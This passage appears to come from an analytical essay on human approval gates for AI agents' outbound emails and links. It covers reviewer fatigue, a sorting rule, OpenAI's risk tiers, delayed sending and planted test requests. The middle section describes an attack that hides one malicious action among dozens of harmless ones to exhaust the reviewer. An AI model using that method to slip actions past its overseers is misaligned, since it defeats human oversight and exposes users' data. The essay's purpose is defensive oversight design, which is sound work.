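`pcL > T + (1 − p)rB + HdL`

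In the example, 1.8 harmful emails a month reach the approver. If each additional prompt lowered his catch rate by 0.1 percentage points, gating another email would prevent more leaks than it caused only if that email had more than a 1 in 420 chance of being harmful. An unflagged email has a chance of about 1 in 4,900, so gating unflagged emails would increase the number of leaks, even if reviewing them took no time.

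Nobody has measured d for email approvals. The catch rate of Anthropic's testers fell from 17 to 5 per cent over a session, or roughly 0.2 percentage points per prompt, though part of that drop may have occurred because some testers stopped answering before the end.

Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, simulated the effect with 125 coding-agent actions. The simulated reviewer caught every dangerous action until the number of requests exceeded a set capacity. The catch rate then fell by two percentage points with each further request, to a minimum of 20 per cent. With a capacity of 25 requests, the reviewer missed 57 per cent of dangerous actions when reviewing every action. When software sent the reviewer only 64 per cent of the actions, 42 per cent of the dangerous ones got through, including those the software had approved itself.

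This result follows from the assumed fatigue, as Turan acknowledges, so it doesn't show how quickly real people tire. Two-thirds of the test actions were dangerous, so the 64 per cent figure doesn't indicate what would happen in an office where 2 emails in 1,000 are harmful.

In the same simulation, an attacker could exploit extra gates by hiding one malicious action among many harmless ones. When the software held 88 per cent of routine actions for approval, adding 50 harmless ones tired the reviewer enough for the attack to succeed 40 per cent of the time. When it held only 26 per cent, the attack began to succeed only when the attacker added about 100.

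### A rule for sorting outbound actions

An organisation can't estimate p and L for every send, but four facts give it a rough idea. The sensitivity of the data mostly determines the loss. The destination affects the chance of harm, since an email to a known supplier is less likely to be a mistake or an attack than one to a stranger. A late reaction can help only if the send can be reversed. A warning can work only if someone is watching, which also determines how long a gate delays the job.

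Taken in order, these steps lead to a treatment:

1. If it wouldn't matter who read the data, let the send go ahead and log it.
2. If legitimate sends of this kind are very rare, or a leak would cost far more than refusing one, deny it.
3. If the organisation has recorded that this recipient may have this type of data, let the send go ahead and log it.
4. If someone is watching, and could cancel or undo the send before an outsider sees the data, warn that person.
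5. Otherwise, use an approval gate with a full prompt. If nobody is available, hold the send and let the rest of the job continue. If it can't wait, refuse it, unless someone has already approved that file for that recipient.

| Outbound action | Treatment |
|---|---|
| Delivery addresses to the usual supplier | Log |
| A sharing link to a new customer, while the account manager is at his desk and can revoke it | Advisory warning |
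| The same link during an overnight job | Approval gate, held until morning |
| The full customer spreadsheet to the usual supplier | Approval gate |
| A password to an outside website | Hard deny |

The supplier appears twice because the organisation has approved sending it addresses but not order values. A list of trusted recipients that ignored the type of data would let the agent send the spreadsheet.

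The rule has weak points. Its first and third steps rely on software that can identify a file's contents, not just its name, and the list of approved recipients tends to grow. Wang and colleagues found only two agent products that had any way to narrow permissions that users had widened, so entries should expire unless somebody renews them.

People may also disagree about what is harmful. Turan had a language model label the same 125 actions as three different reviewers. The pragmatic reviewer considered 87 of them safe, and the cautious one 45. Real employees may differ less or more, but an organisation should write down what counts as sensitive before it asks them to decide.

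In *How to Ask For Permission*, Felt, Egelman and colleagues (2012) proposed a similar rule for smartphone apps, reasoning that all apps share the user's limited attention. Under their rule, the phone grants a permission automatically if the user can easily undo the action or if abuse would merely be annoying. If the user starts the action or can alter it, the phone builds the permission into the task. For example, an app receives only the photos that the user picks from a menu. Of 83 permissions, 16 per cent needed a confirmation dialog and another 6 per cent needed a warning at installation.

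The menu would suit some agents too. If the account manager chose the attachment himself, he would be giving permission as part of his work and wouldn't need a separate prompt. Having him choose doesn't work for overnight jobs, or for files that the agent creates during the task. Felt and colleagues also didn't test whether people read the remaining dialogs more carefully.

The number of prompts depends on the agent's work. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined nearly a million tool calls by its customers' agents and found that only 0.8 per cent appeared irreversible, such as an email to a customer. At that rate, a gate on every irreversible action would hold 8 calls in 1,000. But Claude made these classifications, and almost half the calls came from software engineering. An agent that mainly writes to suppliers would trigger many more prompts.

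### OpenAI's risk tiers

OpenAI sorts app actions differently in its advice to administrators who set up Lockdown Mode, using tiers based on whether the administrator trusts the app and who can see the result. A write action is one that changes something, such as posting a comment or creating a file.

| OpenAI's tier | Actions |
|---|---|
| High risk, not recommended | Any action in an untrusted app; write actions in a trusted app if many people, or unknown people, can see the result |
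| Medium risk, use with caution | Searches of an index that the administrator manages; read actions in a trusted app; write actions in a trusted app if only trusted people can see the result |

There is no low-risk tier of write actions. OpenAI advises administrators to leave a write action off unless they can confirm that a malicious actor cannot see its effects.

This makes sense against prompt injection, because an attacker gains nothing from a result they can't see. An administrator can also judge visibility without knowing what the agent will write, whereas applying the sorting rule requires knowing what data is being sent. OpenAI's approach is safer if the detector is unreliable.

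But visibility doesn't predict ordinary mistakes well. An email tool that can write to anyone falls into the high-risk tier, so the account manager's agent couldn't email the supplier at all. A tool that posts only to a folder shared with the supplier might be medium risk, even if the agent put the full customer spreadsheet there. Administrators also use the tiers to decide in advance which actions to enable, so the tiers don't distinguish between individual emails.

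OpenAI's *Managing app permissions in ChatGPT* says that an action may need extra review if it can affect another service, expose sensitive information or be difficult to undo. Its examples include sending an email and changing sharing settings. With the "Allow low-risk actions" setting, ChatGPT approves low-risk actions itself, and may ask the user about riskier ones or refuse them without asking. OpenAI doesn't list which actions count as low risk, so a user can't predict exactly when ChatGPT will ask.

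These criteria leave out whether anyone is watching. According to OpenAI's *Connected apps in ChatGPT*, eligible users can set up a task that starts when a connected app receives a matching event. A customer's message could therefore trigger a task at 3 a.m., when the account manager is probably asleep.

### Delayed sending

Delayed sending holds an email in a queue, so that the user has time to act on an advisory warning before it goes out.

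By default, Gmail users have five seconds to cancel a message after sending it, and they can extend this to 30 seconds (Levine, 2023, *How to undo send in Gmail for up to 30 seconds*). After that, nobody can recall the message, according to the University of Michigan's *Recall an Email with Undo Send*. That is enough time for someone who notices a misspelt name just after clicking "Send", but an agent's user hasn't clicked anything and may be looking at another screen. That user needs a longer delay and a notice that names the recipient and the attachment.

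Suppose the software holds each flagged email from the worked example for an hour. If the account manager looks at 60 per cent of them in time, and judges them as accurately as reviewers who see the fuller prompt do, about 1.2 harmful emails get out and the monthly cost is about $2,540, compared with $1,560 for the gate. Delayed sending would be the better choice only if waiting for an approver cost about $50 more per legitimate email than an hour in the queue. That could be true of time-sensitive messages when approvers are often away.

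The evidence for delays is thin. In *Privacy Nudges for Social Media*, Wang, Leon and colleagues tested three changes to Facebook with 21 people in 2012. One was a ten-second countdown during which users could cancel or edit a post. They found signs that the changes influenced some people's posts and sometimes prevented unintended disclosures, but they claimed no causal effect. The participants had also written the posts themselves, unlike people reviewing an agent's messages. Published figures on how often a delay stops a wrong email are hard to find, so an organisation would do better to count the cancellations in its own queue.

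Delaying an action works for emails and new sharing links, but it suits web page requests less well because the agent usually needs the page before it can continue.

### Planted test requests

The choice between a gate and a block depends heavily on the catch rate, which an organisation can measure by planting harmless test requests among the real ones. In the worked example, a gate is the better choice if approvers catch more than 53 per cent of the harmful emails they see. If they caught 76 of 100 planted requests, the true rate would probably be between 67 and 83 per cent, which is above that threshold. Reading the 100 requests would take the approvers less than an hour in total.

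Testers should plant some requests at the approval prompt, to measure the approver alone, and some emails before the detector, to measure the detector and the approver together. The emails could also reveal that the detector never flags a certain kind of file. In the example, the approver catches 76 per cent of the harmful emails he sees, but the detector and the approver together catch only 68 per cent of all harmful emails.

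Selecting emails with a detector also makes the tests less likely to put approvers on their guard. About 8 per cent of the 22 flagged emails are already harmful, so adding two tests a month would only double the share that approvers should refuse, to 16 per cent.

Anthropic's experiment with 1,053 testers showed that planted requests can expose a weak approval gate. Each tester received only one planted request, so the experiment couldn't show whether regular tests make approvers more careful.
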